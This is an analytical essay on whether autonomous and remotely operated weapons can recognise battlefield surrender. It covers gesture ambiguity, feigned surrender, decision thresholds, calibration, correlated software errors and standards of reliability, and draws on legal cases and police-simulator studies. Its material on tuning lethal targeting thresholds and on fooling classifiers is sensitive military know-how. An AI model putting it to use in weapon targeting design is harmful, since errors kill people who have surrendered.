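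| Climbing out of a trench | Both wrists high | The hands grip the edge and the body rises towards them | A surrendering man may have to climb out too |
| Waving to comrades | Arms up for several seconds | He faces the comrades and keeps his rifle | People also wave to attract attention to a surrender |
| Shielding the face | Both hands at head height, palms outwards | Bent elbows, hands in front of the eyes, body turned away | The flinch may turn into a surrender |
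| Signalling to a friendly drone | Arms raised towards the drone | He keeps his weapon and has made similar signals before | He may have mistaken an enemy drone for his own |

The last row has a real counterpart. DCAF describes a Ukrainian scheme in which Russian soldiers arrange their surrender by telephone, go to an agreed place and raise their hands when a drone arrives. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge them. A soldier waiting for his own side's drone to deliver ammunition might stand in a field and raise his arms in the same way. The Ukrainian operator knows the gesture means surrender because the soldier arranged it by telephone.

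The position of a weapon is useful evidence of intention. A rifle slung across the chest, for example, is weaker evidence of hostility than one in the hands. But a system can easily use this evidence badly. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still meet that description. The software would also need to detect that he had let go of the rifle and was not reaching for it.

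A camera can also miss a hidden weapon. In *Korbely*, a case from the Hungarian uprising of 1956, officers confronted a group of insurgents. One insurgent said the group was unarmed, but a policeman the insurgents had disarmed said their leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a gun. The first insurgent asked Kaszás to give it up. Kaszás quarrelled with the officer in front of him, then drew a pistol from his coat pocket, and the officers' men shot him. The Court found that he drew it "with unknown intentions". He might have been about to fire the pistol or hand it over, and either action would begin with much the same movement. The Court did not have to decide which he intended, because he had carried the pistol secretly and had never clearly signalled surrender.

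Movement can contradict a signal of surrender. In the *Pellworm* case of 1922, the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held that hauling down a ship's flag was not a sufficient sign of surrender if the ship changed course at the same time. On land, a man with raised hands may walk slowly towards the enemy, which is consistent with surrender, or edge towards a machine gun, which is not. A system that looked only at single frames would score the two alike.

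If the drone has already been recording, earlier frames can help show what a gesture means. Suppose the last frame shows a man standing with both hands high. He may have spent the previous ten seconds putting down his rifle, looking up at the drone and raising his hands, or he may have just passed a crate up to a comrade and let go of it. The stored video distinguishes the two at once. If the system instead took two more seconds to see what he does next, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would come 40 metres closer.

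A person's recent actions can also mislead a classifier. According to the British manual that DCAF cites, a combatant may fight until the moment he surrenders without losing his right to quarter, so a man who was shooting five seconds ago can validly surrender. A classifier trained mostly on video in which people who shoot go on shooting might learn to treat recent fire as strong evidence against surrender, and so fail to recognise when men under attack give up.

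### When only part of a group surrenders

Surrender protects individuals, so the system has to classify each person separately. In a practice question DCAF sets for soldiers, several enemy fighters 50 metres away shout that they surrender, leave their trench, lay down their weapons and raise their hands, while others in the same force keep shooting. DCAF answers that nobody may target those who have surrendered, but that the fight with the rest goes on and the surrendered men may be caught in the crossfire.

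Even if a system read every pose correctly, it could fail by giving the whole group one label. If it used a majority vote, it would label two surrendering men as targets because three men beside them were firing. If it protected everyone as soon as one man raised his hands, it would also protect the three gunmen. Labelling each man separately avoids both mistakes, but the weapon may not be able to hit only the men labelled as targets. A rifle can be aimed at one man, while a grenade's fragments reach everyone around him. DCAF and Buchan both accept that an attack on a lawful target may incidentally harm people who have surrendered, as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. So even after the system recognises a surrender, someone has to weigh the harm to the surrendering men against the military advantage of killing the others.

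In another of DCAF's questions, 40 soldiers, watched through binoculars, put down their weapons 200 metres away and start walking over. At 50 metres, 20 of them break into a run. DCAF admits that they may be running from danger, perhaps from their own side's fire, and says that it matters whether anyone had told them to walk. It still concludes that the runners can be attacked, and that the attacker must then assess whether the other 20 are part of a trick. The conclusion about the runners is stronger than the reasoning for it, because genuine deserters would run towards the enemy if shells from their own artillery were landing behind them.

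The danger may also come from the captors. According to DCAF's account of the Malmedy massacre of December 1944, American soldiers were surrendering when a German officer began shooting at them. They panicked and ran, and the Germans shot them as they fled. Anyone judging the men only from the moment they started to run would not have known why they were running. Software given a few seconds of video might detect the cause, but only if it tracked the captors as well as the captives.

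### Feigned surrender

Feigned surrender is a real signal given to deceive. When a soldier uses it to kill, injure or capture an enemy, it is perfidy. DCAF reports that US Marines died in at least two ambushes during the 2003 Iraq war after Iraqis, some of them in civilian clothes, pretended to surrender and opened fire when the Marines approached. American soldiers then became much more cautious and far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave as expected while surrendering. DCAF's source is a Heritage Foundation commentary of 26 March 2003, written within a week of the invasion's start, so the details may be unreliable.

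A second case comes from Mosul in 2017, where Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to Iraqi forces to carry out a mass suicide attack. DCAF, which relies on an ABC News report of 11 July that year, says the Iraqis told the fighters to come forward in small groups and they refused. Their refusal was better evidence of deceit than anything in their posture. The evidence from Sri Lanka is weaker. In 2001 the head of the Sri Lankan army said the Tamil Tigers often hid armed fighters and suicide bombers among people surrendering. He was explaining why his army had reported many dead Tigers and very few prisoners, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the enemy. None of these accounts shows what share of surrenders are false.

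Sparrow argues that enemies could repeatedly exploit a weapon that cannot detect deceit. A gun crew could raise their hands whenever the weapon came within range, wait for it to leave and then return to their gun. Nobody could identify and punish the crew if the weapon neither recorded nor transmitted what happened, and if they destroyed the weapon, any recording on board might also be lost. Losing the recording is less of a problem with a remotely operated weapon because its operator is already watching the video. This deception differs from fooling the detector with printed patterns, because the software has read the gesture correctly.

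If the crew open fire as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack, Sparrow accepts that the weapon could plausibly recognise the betrayal. The case is harder if the same crew then raise their hands again. To attack them now, he argues, the weapon would have to be extremely confident both that the first signal was meant to deceive and that the second is too. It would also have to establish that these are the same people, which a tracker cannot guarantee after losing sight of them. Two of the men may have surrendered honestly while a third, out of view, fired the gun. Or all three may have faked the first surrender but mean the second because they have run out of ammunition.

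A crew that resumes fighting after surrendering can regain legal protection by surrendering again. The ICRC commentary, in a passage that DCAF quotes, allows countermeasures after a hostile act only until the person is, or should be, recognised as hors de combat "once again". A rule that ignored all later signals from anyone who had resumed fighting would be simple to program, but a weapon following it would sometimes kill people whose second surrender was genuine.

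Returning to the fight after surrendering does not always prove deceit either. Sparrow points out that soldiers might surrender to a weapon that cannot take prisoners, knowing that this would save their lives but not keep them out of the war. If no troops came to collect them, he thinks they would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Existing guidance for human captors is similar. A manual on air and missile warfare, which DCAF quotes, requires a unit that cannot escort its prisoners to a camp to release them unharmed, and DCAF applies this even when they may well rejoin the enemy. Sparrow worries that armies would come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he calls disastrous.

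Sparrow reports Coleman's view that surrender is possible only when a unit is there to accept it and take control. If so, nobody could surrender to an autonomous weapon operating alone, and it would have no surrenders to recognise. Sparrow thinks this would arguably make it unethical to use such weapons in many roles. Coleman's view does not easily account for a case from 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to a low-flying American Pioneer drone, and coalition troops landed later and took them prisoner. The drone could not accept the surrender itself, but people were watching its video and could send someone to accept it.

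A fair reply to Sparrow is that humans can't read sincerity from a gesture either. A soldier who feigns surrender copies the real signal as closely as he can, and the Marines in Iraq were deceived at close range. But people can use more than the gesture to judge intention. They may know what the unit did yesterday, and they can order a man to open his coat or come forward alone and see whether he obeys. An operator with a loudspeaker on his drone could do some of this, and software might too, but both would need more information than the man's raised arms provide.

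The law protects a person who clearly signals surrender until he commits a hostile act or tries to escape, even if the attacker is not sure he is sincere. A camera might detect either of those acts. Sparrow, again following Coleman, allows one exception: an attacker may fire on people who appear to be clearly signalling surrender if it is reasonable to conclude that they mean to betray that signal. That conclusion needs evidence, such as a visible explosive belt or a refusal to obey safe instructions. The mere possibility of a trick can't be enough, because any surrender could be a trick.

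## From error rates to the decision to fire

Neither an operator nor a weapon can be certain that a man is surrendering, so both have to act on evidence that is sometimes wrong. No single figure from a manufacturer, such as "95 per cent accurate", can settle whether the weapon may fire. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, uses a rifle to illustrate the general problem. How often the rifle jams depends on whether someone fires it in a laboratory or a sandy desert, and on whether a trained soldier keeps it clean. With surrender, much also depends on how many of the people in front of the weapon are giving up.

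### The same error rates with different base rates

In an example with invented numbers, a weapon encounters 1,000 people, of whom 50 are surrendering and 950 are fighters whom the law allows it to attack. The software misses 5 per cent of the surrenders and wrongly reads 5 per cent of the fighters as surrendering. On average, it will recognise 47.5 of the surrendering people and miss 2.5. It will also read 47.5 fighters as surrendering, so half of its surrender readings are wrong, even though it is right about 95 per cent of the people it encounters.

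Software that never reported a surrender would also be right about 95 per cent of the people it assessed, but the weapon would attack all 50 who had surrendered.

The base rate is the share of people who are surrendering. In the table, both error rates stay at 5 per cent and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Surrenders missed | Surrenders recognised | False surrender readings | Share of surrender readings that are wrong | Share of people attacked who are surrendering |
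|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 91% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10 | 190 | 40 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 25 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 5% |

When surrender is rare, most of the software's surrender readings are wrong, and an operator might stop trusting them. When a unit collapses and half its soldiers give up, the readings are far more reliable, but the weapon attacks ten times as many surrendering people as it did at a base rate of 5 per cent. The software is the same in both cases, and a surrendering soldier's risk of being missed is one in 20 in every row.

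### A threshold based on costs

If the software gives a probability of surrender, someone has to choose the decision threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way of doing this when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is surrendering, $M$ the cost of attacking a surrendering person and $F$ the cost of sparing a fighter. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the weapon fires, the expected cost is $pM$, and if it holds fire, the expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Holding fire is better when

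$$(1-p)F<pM,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If $M$ is nine times $F$, the threshold is 10 per cent. The weapon should then spare a man if there is a 15 per cent chance that he is surrendering, even though he is probably still fighting. Elkan gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. He also points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50 per cent. A developer who kept that default would be treating the death of a surrendering man as no worse than the escape of a fighter.

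The formula doesn't specify how bad each error is. A machine-gunner who has pinned down a platoon is more dangerous to spare than a man carrying a crate, so $F$ would change from one target to the next. If sparing the gunner were three times as bad as attacking a surrendering man, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

Measuring gains and losses from different starting points, which Elkan warns against, can also move the threshold. A planner who counts killing a fighter as a gain of 1 and sparing him as a loss of 1 has counted the same military advantage twice. With $M$ at 9, this raises the threshold from 10 to 18 per cent.

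Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons, describe something similar for doubt about whether a person is a civilian. They argue that someone would have to set a "doubt threshold" at which the weapon holds fire, and that commanders might adjust it before launch or even during a mission. They consider more doubt acceptable on a "hot" battlefield than in a calmer place. Their legal test is whether a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate, and they admit that turning this into an algorithm would be very hard. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian, but Article 41 contains no such presumption for surrender.

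If only 0.5 per cent of people are surrendering, a person whom the software reads as surrendering has just a 9 per cent chance of actually doing so. This is below the cost rule's 10 per cent threshold, so the weapon would fire even at people it had read as surrendering. If more than about two thirds were surrendering, the weapon would spare everyone, including those it read as fighting. Graded scores would soften both results, because an unusually clear signal could still move the probability across the threshold. But a man with his hands up would still be in more danger when few of his comrades had surrendered, whereas the test under Article 41 is only whether he himself has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

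### Protection as a right

Many lawyers and philosophers would reject the cost rule for a more basic reason: they regard protection from attack as a right, which a commander may not trade against military advantage however carefully he chooses $M$ and $F$. Haque (2012) makes this kind of argument about civilians in *Killing in the Fog of War*. He objects that weighing costs alone ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and would sometimes permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians.

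Haque proposes that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that his target is a combatant before he may attack. Only above that minimum may the consequences of error affect how much more certainty he needs. If the target poses no immediate threat, a targeted killing nearly always requires conclusive reason to believe that he is a combatant. Soldiers must also take whatever risks are necessary to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire. This requirement seems easier to meet with a drone, since a second pass to look at a man's hands risks only the machine.

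Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would replace reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence standard, which requires that the person is more likely than not to be a lawful target. Applied to surrender, this standard would stop the weapon from attacking anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of surrendering. It would protect a man beside the machine gun with a 70 per cent chance of surrendering, whom the cost rule would allow the weapon to attack. It would not protect the man who signals clearly but is given only a 9 per cent chance of surrendering because surrender is rare.

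A fixed limit on missed surrenders would help a person who is trying to surrender. A tester would run the software on recordings of real and acted surrenders, lower the decision threshold until it missed no more than, say, 1 per cent of them, and accept the resulting false surrender readings. The limit would stay the same regardless of how common surrender is or how valuable the target is.

Such a limit could mean sparing many more fighters. Suppose that cutting the miss rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the rate of false surrender readings from 5 to 20 per cent. In the original 1,000 encounters, the weapon would fail to recognise 0.5 surrendering people instead of 2.5, but would spare 190 fighters instead of 47.5. Under the cost rule, this would be worthwhile only if attacking a surrendering person were at least 71 times as bad as sparing a fighter. An army unwilling to spare that many fighters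 could decide not to use the weapon against people, but under a fixed limit it could not raise the threshold.

Someone who regards protection as an absolute right could also object to the fixed limit, because it still allows some deaths. The limit is also an average, so a tester would have to apply it separately to each kind of surrender signal, which would require many more recordings.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on the law of armed conflict, defends the use of weapons that people expect to make mistakes. Its example is an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building, while an armed drone would probably shoot three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The article argues that the commander would be attacking the command centre with either weapon, so if the bomb is lawful, the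 drone is too, and he may be obliged to choose the drone.

The comparison is useful because how much an error rate matters depends partly on what the force would otherwise have used, but it works less well for surrender. A drone sent to clear a trench is looking for people to attack, and if it selects a man with his hands up, he is its target, not a bystander near one. Article 41 forbids making him the object of attack, and the value of the trench cannot excuse the harm. The paper also claims that machines can reliably recognise people laying down arms and raising their hands, but gives no error rate to support this.

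### When a probability means what it says

Every threshold so far assumes that the software's probabilities are accurate. Calibration is the degree to which they match what happens. If a system is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 10 per cent probability of surrendering are doing so. Software can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling who is surrendering. For example, if 5 per cent of the people it assesses are surrendering, software that gives everybody a probability of 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

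The opposite can happen too. Elkan describes naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier that usually ranks examples in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Such a system might correctly judge a man with half-hidden arms more likely to be surrendering than a man aiming a rifle, but put the probability at 2 per cent when the true figure was 15. If the threshold for holding fire were 10 per cent, the weapon would fire when it should not. Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability and using that score as the threshold.

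A change in the base rate upsets calibration, but in a way that engineers can correct. Elkan proves how a probability should change if the base rate shifts from $b$ in training to $b'$ in use. In terms of odds, his result is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. Surrender is rare, so a developer might train the software on equal numbers of surrendering and fighting people. At a real base rate of 5 per cent, a score of 50 per cent would then mean a probability of only 5 per cent, and the software would need a score of about 68 per cent to reach the 10 per cent threshold. If half of the enemy then began to surrender and nobody reset the system, the weapon would fire at a man who scored 60 per cent, although he was more likely than not to be surrendering.

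The formula works only if both surrendering people and everyone else look the same in use as they did in training, and domain shift breaks this condition. In another invented example, 50 of every 1,000 people who score 5 per cent in daylight are surrendering, so the score is right. At night, the pose estimator misses some raised wrists and places them at people's sides. More surrendering people then receive low scores, and 150 of every 1,000 people who score 5 per cent are surrendering. The weapon still fires because the score is 5 per cent, although the true figure is 15 per cent. Correcting this error would take labelled footage from the new conditions, which may not be available when an attack begins.

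Ordinary testing can miss the problem. Developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test parts, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes, so the test cannot measure calibration with different cameras, places and weather.

A network can also be extremely confident when it misidentifies an image unlike anything in its training data. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which neural networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The experiment dates from 2015 and was designed to fool the networks, so it does not show how often current software would make such errors on a battlefield. The search for this report found no measurement of calibration for recognising surrender, in any conditions.

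### Why more frames may not help

A drone records many frames, and a few extra looks would remove most missed surrenders if the errors were independent. In that case, if each look misses 5 per cent of surrenders, the chance that three looks all miss the same man is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125 per cent. A weapon that held fire whenever any of the three looks indicated surrender would then miss one surrender in 8,000.

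It would also spare more fighters who have not surrendered. If each look has a 5 per cent chance of falsely reading surrender, the chance of at least one false reading in three looks is about 14 per cent. A majority vote of the three looks would reduce both error rates to about 0.7 per cent, again only if the errors are independent.

Errors in three successive frames often won't be independent. If a wall hides a man's arms, it hides them in all three. Suppose that something blocks the view throughout the encounter in 4 per cent of surrenders, and that random errors account for the remaining 1 percentage point of a 5 per cent miss rate. Checking three frames would remove nearly all the random errors but none of those caused by the blocked view, so the miss rate would fall to about 4 per cent, not to the 0.0125 per cent expected if the errors were independent.

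An unfamiliar posture has the same effect as the wall. More frames would have done little to help Salih and colleagues' hand-written rule recognise the two gestures it almost always missed. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart also have the same light, angle and blur, so a second frame is much more useful if the view has changed.

### Recognition that comes too late

Software can recognise a man's surrender correctly but too late to save him. Suppose a munition is approaching him at 20 metres per second, and its software takes three seconds to recognise his surrender. If the munition then needs one more second to turn away safely, it will travel 80 metres in total, so he must begin his signal while it is at least that far away. If he raises his hands when it is 70 metres away, the software will recognise his surrender with 10 metres to go, and the munition will hit him.

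An accuracy test would count that reading as a success. The keypoint system that Sethupathy and colleagues measured would return its first result when the munition was 49 metres away, while their slower vision-language model would return one only after the munition had hit. A useful test would therefore record the distance at which each signal began and whether the weapon could still abort.

Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily solve this. Scharre compares it to giving someone a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control" if the person is not paying attention. The supervisor of a drone would also have to wait for the video to arrive, understand it and send a command back.

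The search found no documented case of a weapon that recognised a surrender too late to abort the attack. Such cases would be hard to document, because the explosion might destroy the munition's records and kill the person who signalled surrender.

### Losing track of who surrendered

A tracking error can make a system lose a surrender it correctly recognised. Suppose two soldiers have put down their rifles and raised their hands, and are now sitting in a ditch with their hands lowered. Smoke drifts across them, and when it clears, the tracker gives both men new ID numbers. Their legal status has not changed, but the software no longer connects them with the surrender it recorded.

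A designer could make the weapon treat anyone who appears near a recent surrender as protected until there is evidence otherwise. This would sometimes spare a nearby fighter who had not surrendered. The alternative is to treat each new track as hostile by default, which puts the whole risk of a tracking failure on the people who surrendered.

The search found no weapon incident of this kind either, but self-driving cars provide a partial parallel. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars did not reliably wait for school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A school bus is a far easier case than a surrendering soldier, because it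 is large, its signals are standard and they stay on until it is safe to pass.

### Status that does not reach the next weapon

The drone that recognised the two men's surrender may have to leave because its battery is low. Unless it passes on what it recorded, the next drone will find two unarmed soldiers sitting in a ditch, and the law usually allows an attack on unarmed soldiers who have not surrendered.

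Crewed forces have made similar mistakes even when someone on their own side had the relevant information. In October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to *A Dichotomic Lens of Military Value and Accountability* (2021), a law review article, the aircraft had left its base early, without the list of protected buildings, and its video feed then failed. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after a close visual pass. Schmitt and Thurnher attribute the mistake partly to errors aboard the radar aircraft monitoring the area.

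A list of coordinates can protect a hospital for months because the hospital doesn't move, but men who have surrendered may walk 200 metres in a few minutes. A message about them would need to give the time, their last position and direction, and some way of telling them from other soldiers nearby. It would also need updating if one of them picked up a rifle. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as Schmitt and Thurnher quote it, requires a weapon to stop or request further human input if it cannot finish an engagement in the intended time. That would limit how long a weapon could act on old information, but it would not give a newly launched drone any information about a surrender five minutes earlier.

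People may not act on correct information even when they have it. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them. The ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing. The official investigation, which Schmitt and Thurnher cite, suggested that stress and an unconscious tendency to fit data to the attack the crew expected may have contributed. The operator of a remotely operated weapon could similarly misread a correct warning that a man is surrendering, especially if the operator had just seen him shooting.

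### The same mistake in every weapon

One soldier may fail to notice that a man has his hands behind his head while the soldier next to him notices, but identical drones running the same software would probably all make the same mistake. Scharre argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every copy, so armies should consider the damage that all the copies in use could do before anyone fixes the flaw.

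A 5 per cent miss rate, averaged over many units, could mean very different risks for any one unit. If the errors are independent, the software would miss about five of 100 surrendering soldiers. If it misses only people with their hands behind their heads, it could miss all 100 in a unit that teaches its soldiers to surrender that way.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later, as Valdes-Dapena reported for CNN in *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*, the company found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of the unusual angle. Because both cars made the same error, the second was not an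 independent check on the first.

Shared software does let an engineer correct every copy. Waymo says in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it updated its whole fleet between 20 December and 12 January, so some cars may have kept the fault for a month after the crashes. The school bus fault was harder to remove. It affected 3,067 vehicles, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all of them had new software by 17 November. But Education Week (2026) quotes the school district in Austin, Texas, as saying that its buses kept recording violations after the recall and the update.

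Those buses had cameras, and the district reported what they recorded to the police. A force using single-use munitions might have no comparable outside record. It could use hundreds of them in ordinary operations before anyone noticed that the people whose surrender they failed to recognise had all surrendered in the same way. An operator controlling a weapon remotely could stop before the next attack after recognising the first mistake, but autonomous weapons already in flight with no link to an operator would repeat the mistake until they ran out of ammunition or targets.

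## How reliable a system would have to be

The drone above the trench will miss some surrenders, and so would an infantryman in its place. Sparrow describes three standards an army might use to judge the drone: recognising surrender as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers do when they make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He does not choose between them. Which one a person accepts depends largely on why they think it is wrong to attack someone who has surrendered.

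### As good as soldiers in the field

The lowest standard appeals to people who value the laws of war because they prevent suffering. If soldiers miss 10 of every 100 surrenders and a machine misses 5, replacing the soldiers with the machine spares 5 people. An army that waited for a better machine would go on killing 5 more people in every 100 in the meantime.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of this view, although he was writing about attacks on the wrong people in general, not about surrender in particular. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, a comparison of soldiers with autonomous weapons, summarise his six reasons for expecting machines to do better:

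- They have no instinct for self-preservation, so they can keep gathering information even at the risk of destruction.
- Their sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes.
- They feel no fear, hatred or exhaustion.
- They are free of "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency to disregard whatever contradicts one's expectations.
- They can combine information faster and from more sources.
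- When they work alongside soldiers, they can report the soldiers' crimes.

Arkin calls the human record "dismal" and thinks that using better machines could become a moral requirement.

His first reason is the strongest in the case of surrender. A frightened soldier may shoot at a man whose hands he cannot see, while a drone can go round for another look. But a remote operator is out of danger too, so this reason supports remotely operated weapons as much as autonomous ones. The fourth reason is doubtful because a classifier's training data also gives it something like expectations.

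The best objection to using soldiers' actual record as the standard is that it includes soldiers who never looked for surrender. Sparrow points out that some are negligent in checking and others do not bother. If an army found that its soldiers missed 10 per cent of surrenders for this reason, it ought to retrain or punish them, and it would be odd to make their failure rate the standard for a weapon.

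Arkin's side can reply that a standard does not help a surrendering person if the soldiers who would be sent instead of the machine do not meet it. This is a good reply as long as machines only carry out attacks that soldiers would have made anyway, but cheap drones may lead to more attacks. Drones that miss 5 per cent of 300 surrenders would attack 15 surrendering people, while soldiers who miss 10 per cent of 100 would attack 10.

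### Every reasonable effort

The second standard compares the machine only with soldiers who check properly before they fire. Its moral premise is that a surrendering soldier has a claim on his enemy, which the enemy cannot weaken by sending a robot. Sparrow thinks anyone who bases the protection of surrendering soldiers on duties and rights, as followers of Kant do, should demand at least this standard.

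He also sets out the objection that the standard confuses blame with duty. A soldier who checks carefully and still kills a man who has surrendered may deserve no blame, but he has failed in his duty not to attack that man. Our willingness to forgive him is a poor reason to accept the same failure rate in a machine.

One reply is that engineers could measure reasonable effort. A tester could show recordings to trained soldiers who are in no danger and have time to look, and count the surrenders they miss. The search for this report found no such figure. The standard also fits the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 fairly well. A machine makes no effort of its own, so the standard would apply to whether the people who designed, tested and launched it had done enough, including fitting a good enough camera.

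### Near perfection

Sparrow considers the third standard, near perfection, more contentious but still arguable. People who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all. Soldiers have limited senses and attention, but there is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine could recognise objects or intentions, so he sees no reason to treat human performance as the measure. He does not ask for complete perfection because even a reliable system can occasionally fail.

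Better software cannot prevent every mistake, because some of the evidence may be missing from the image, as when a wall hides a soldier's hands. To avoid nearly every mistake in such cases, a weapon would have to hold fire whenever its view was doubtful, and it would then spare a great many fighters. Someone who believes in the third standard can accept this and say that a weapon with a poor view should not fire at people. But holding fire can also lead to deaths if the man in view is a machine-gunner, and an army that gave up the drone might shell the trench instead, with even less chance of noticing a surrender. Near perfection is therefore easier to defend for a drone used to hunt soldiers who pose no immediate threat than for one used to protect troops under attack.

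### Three hostages in Shejaiya

The first two standards both require some idea of how well people recognise surrender. In one well-documented failure, Israeli soldiers shot dead three Israeli hostages in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, on 15 December 2023. CNN (2023) names them as Yotam Haim, Alon Shimriz and Samer Talalka, whom Hamas had kidnapped on 7 October. This was not strictly a missed surrender, because the men were trying to reach safety rather than surrender as fighters, but they used one of the best-known surrender signals.

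The army published its account in *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023). A soldier identified three figures as threats and fired, killing two. The third fled into a building, and commanders ordered their men to hold fire so they could identify him. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard shouts in Hebrew of "help" and "they are shooting at me". He repeated the order and called the man towards them. The man came out, and two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

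Aerial footage showed that all three were shirtless and that one was waving a white flag. Michigan Public (2023) had already reported both details from the preliminary inquiry a day after the shooting. The IDF, the Israeli army, said the man with the flag was standing where the soldier who fired first had only a limited view of him.

The soldiers' expectations mattered at least as much as what they could see. Five days earlier, other troops had heard cries of "help" and "hostages" from inside a building during a battle and had thought the cries were a trick to lure them in. The day before the shooting, a drone had filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men died. The army suspected another trap because barrels of a kind it associated with booby traps stood nearby. The drone's camera had worked well, but the people who assessed its pictures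 drew the wrong conclusion.

The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the deaths were preventable. The men had held up a white flag and had not moved threateningly, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. Officials said the soldiers broke the rules of engagement but acted without malice (Washington Times, 2023). The army was investigating itself, but it still criticised its own soldiers. One case cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many people approached Israeli soldiers with white flags and lived.

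### Police officers in a simulator

Experiments can supply a rate, though for police officers, not soldiers. *Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) tested 36 officers on video scenes in which a suspect suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. The officers took the test twice, once with and once without the threat of a cannon that shot small plastic bullets at them.

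*The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment, reports that the officers had served for about 15 years on average. They stood five metres from a life-size screen and went through 48 scenes in each condition. They shot about 12 per cent of the surrendering suspects when the cannon was off and about 18 per cent when it was on. The summary calls these shootings false alarms, but in the terms used here they are missed surrenders.

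Eye trackers worn by 20 of the officers showed that anxiety hardly changed where they looked. When officers shot at surrendering suspects, they fired about a tenth of a second sooner than they did at armed ones, which suggests that they did not wait to see whether the suspect had a gun. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see. In the terms of the previous section, anxiety had moved their decision threshold.

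A related experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers’ shooting behavior* (2012), found that anxious officers shot an approaching suspect earlier. It suggests that they judged the distance as accurately as before but felt threatened sooner. This could matter a lot in a surrender, since captors often order people to walk towards them.

Training affects the results too. *Across the Thin Blue Line*, by Correll, Park and colleagues, compared police officers with members of the public on simulated decisions to shoot Black and White targets. The officers were faster and more accurate overall, but both groups showed racial bias in how quickly they responded. An engineer aiming to match "human performance" would therefore have to specify which humans and under what conditions.

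The search found no experiment that measured how people react when someone with his hands up suddenly moves them, for example to reach for a pistol. The officers in the cannon experiment took about half a second to fire at an armed suspect. That was a different task, but if the delay is similar, a captor who waits to see a weapon gives a man faking surrender about a half-second head start. This gives a frightened captor a reason to shoot at the first odd movement.

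None of these rates carries over directly to combat. The suspects appeared suddenly and at close range, whereas soldiers may watch a trench for an hour from 200 metres away. Combat is also much more frightening than facing plastic bullets, so soldiers at close quarters might do worse than the officers. A drone operator far from the fighting has less reason to fear for himself and might do better. But he may still fear for the troops he is protecting, and he has a poorer view than an officer at five metres.

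### What casualty records add

Devitt and colleagues report an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had deliberately accepted the harm, but human error caused the vast majority. The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. They often did so by linking intelligence to the wrong person or place, or by seeing hostile intent in innocent behaviour.

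Trabucco and Heller also report that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan. The two figures are not independent, since both come from work by Larry Lewis, one of Devitt's co-authors. In one Afghan case, American soldiers mistook women and girls cutting grass for male fighters and their sickles for guns, and killed one and wounded four. During the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire from American forces accounted for 27 of the 35 tanks and armoured fighting vehicles they lost.

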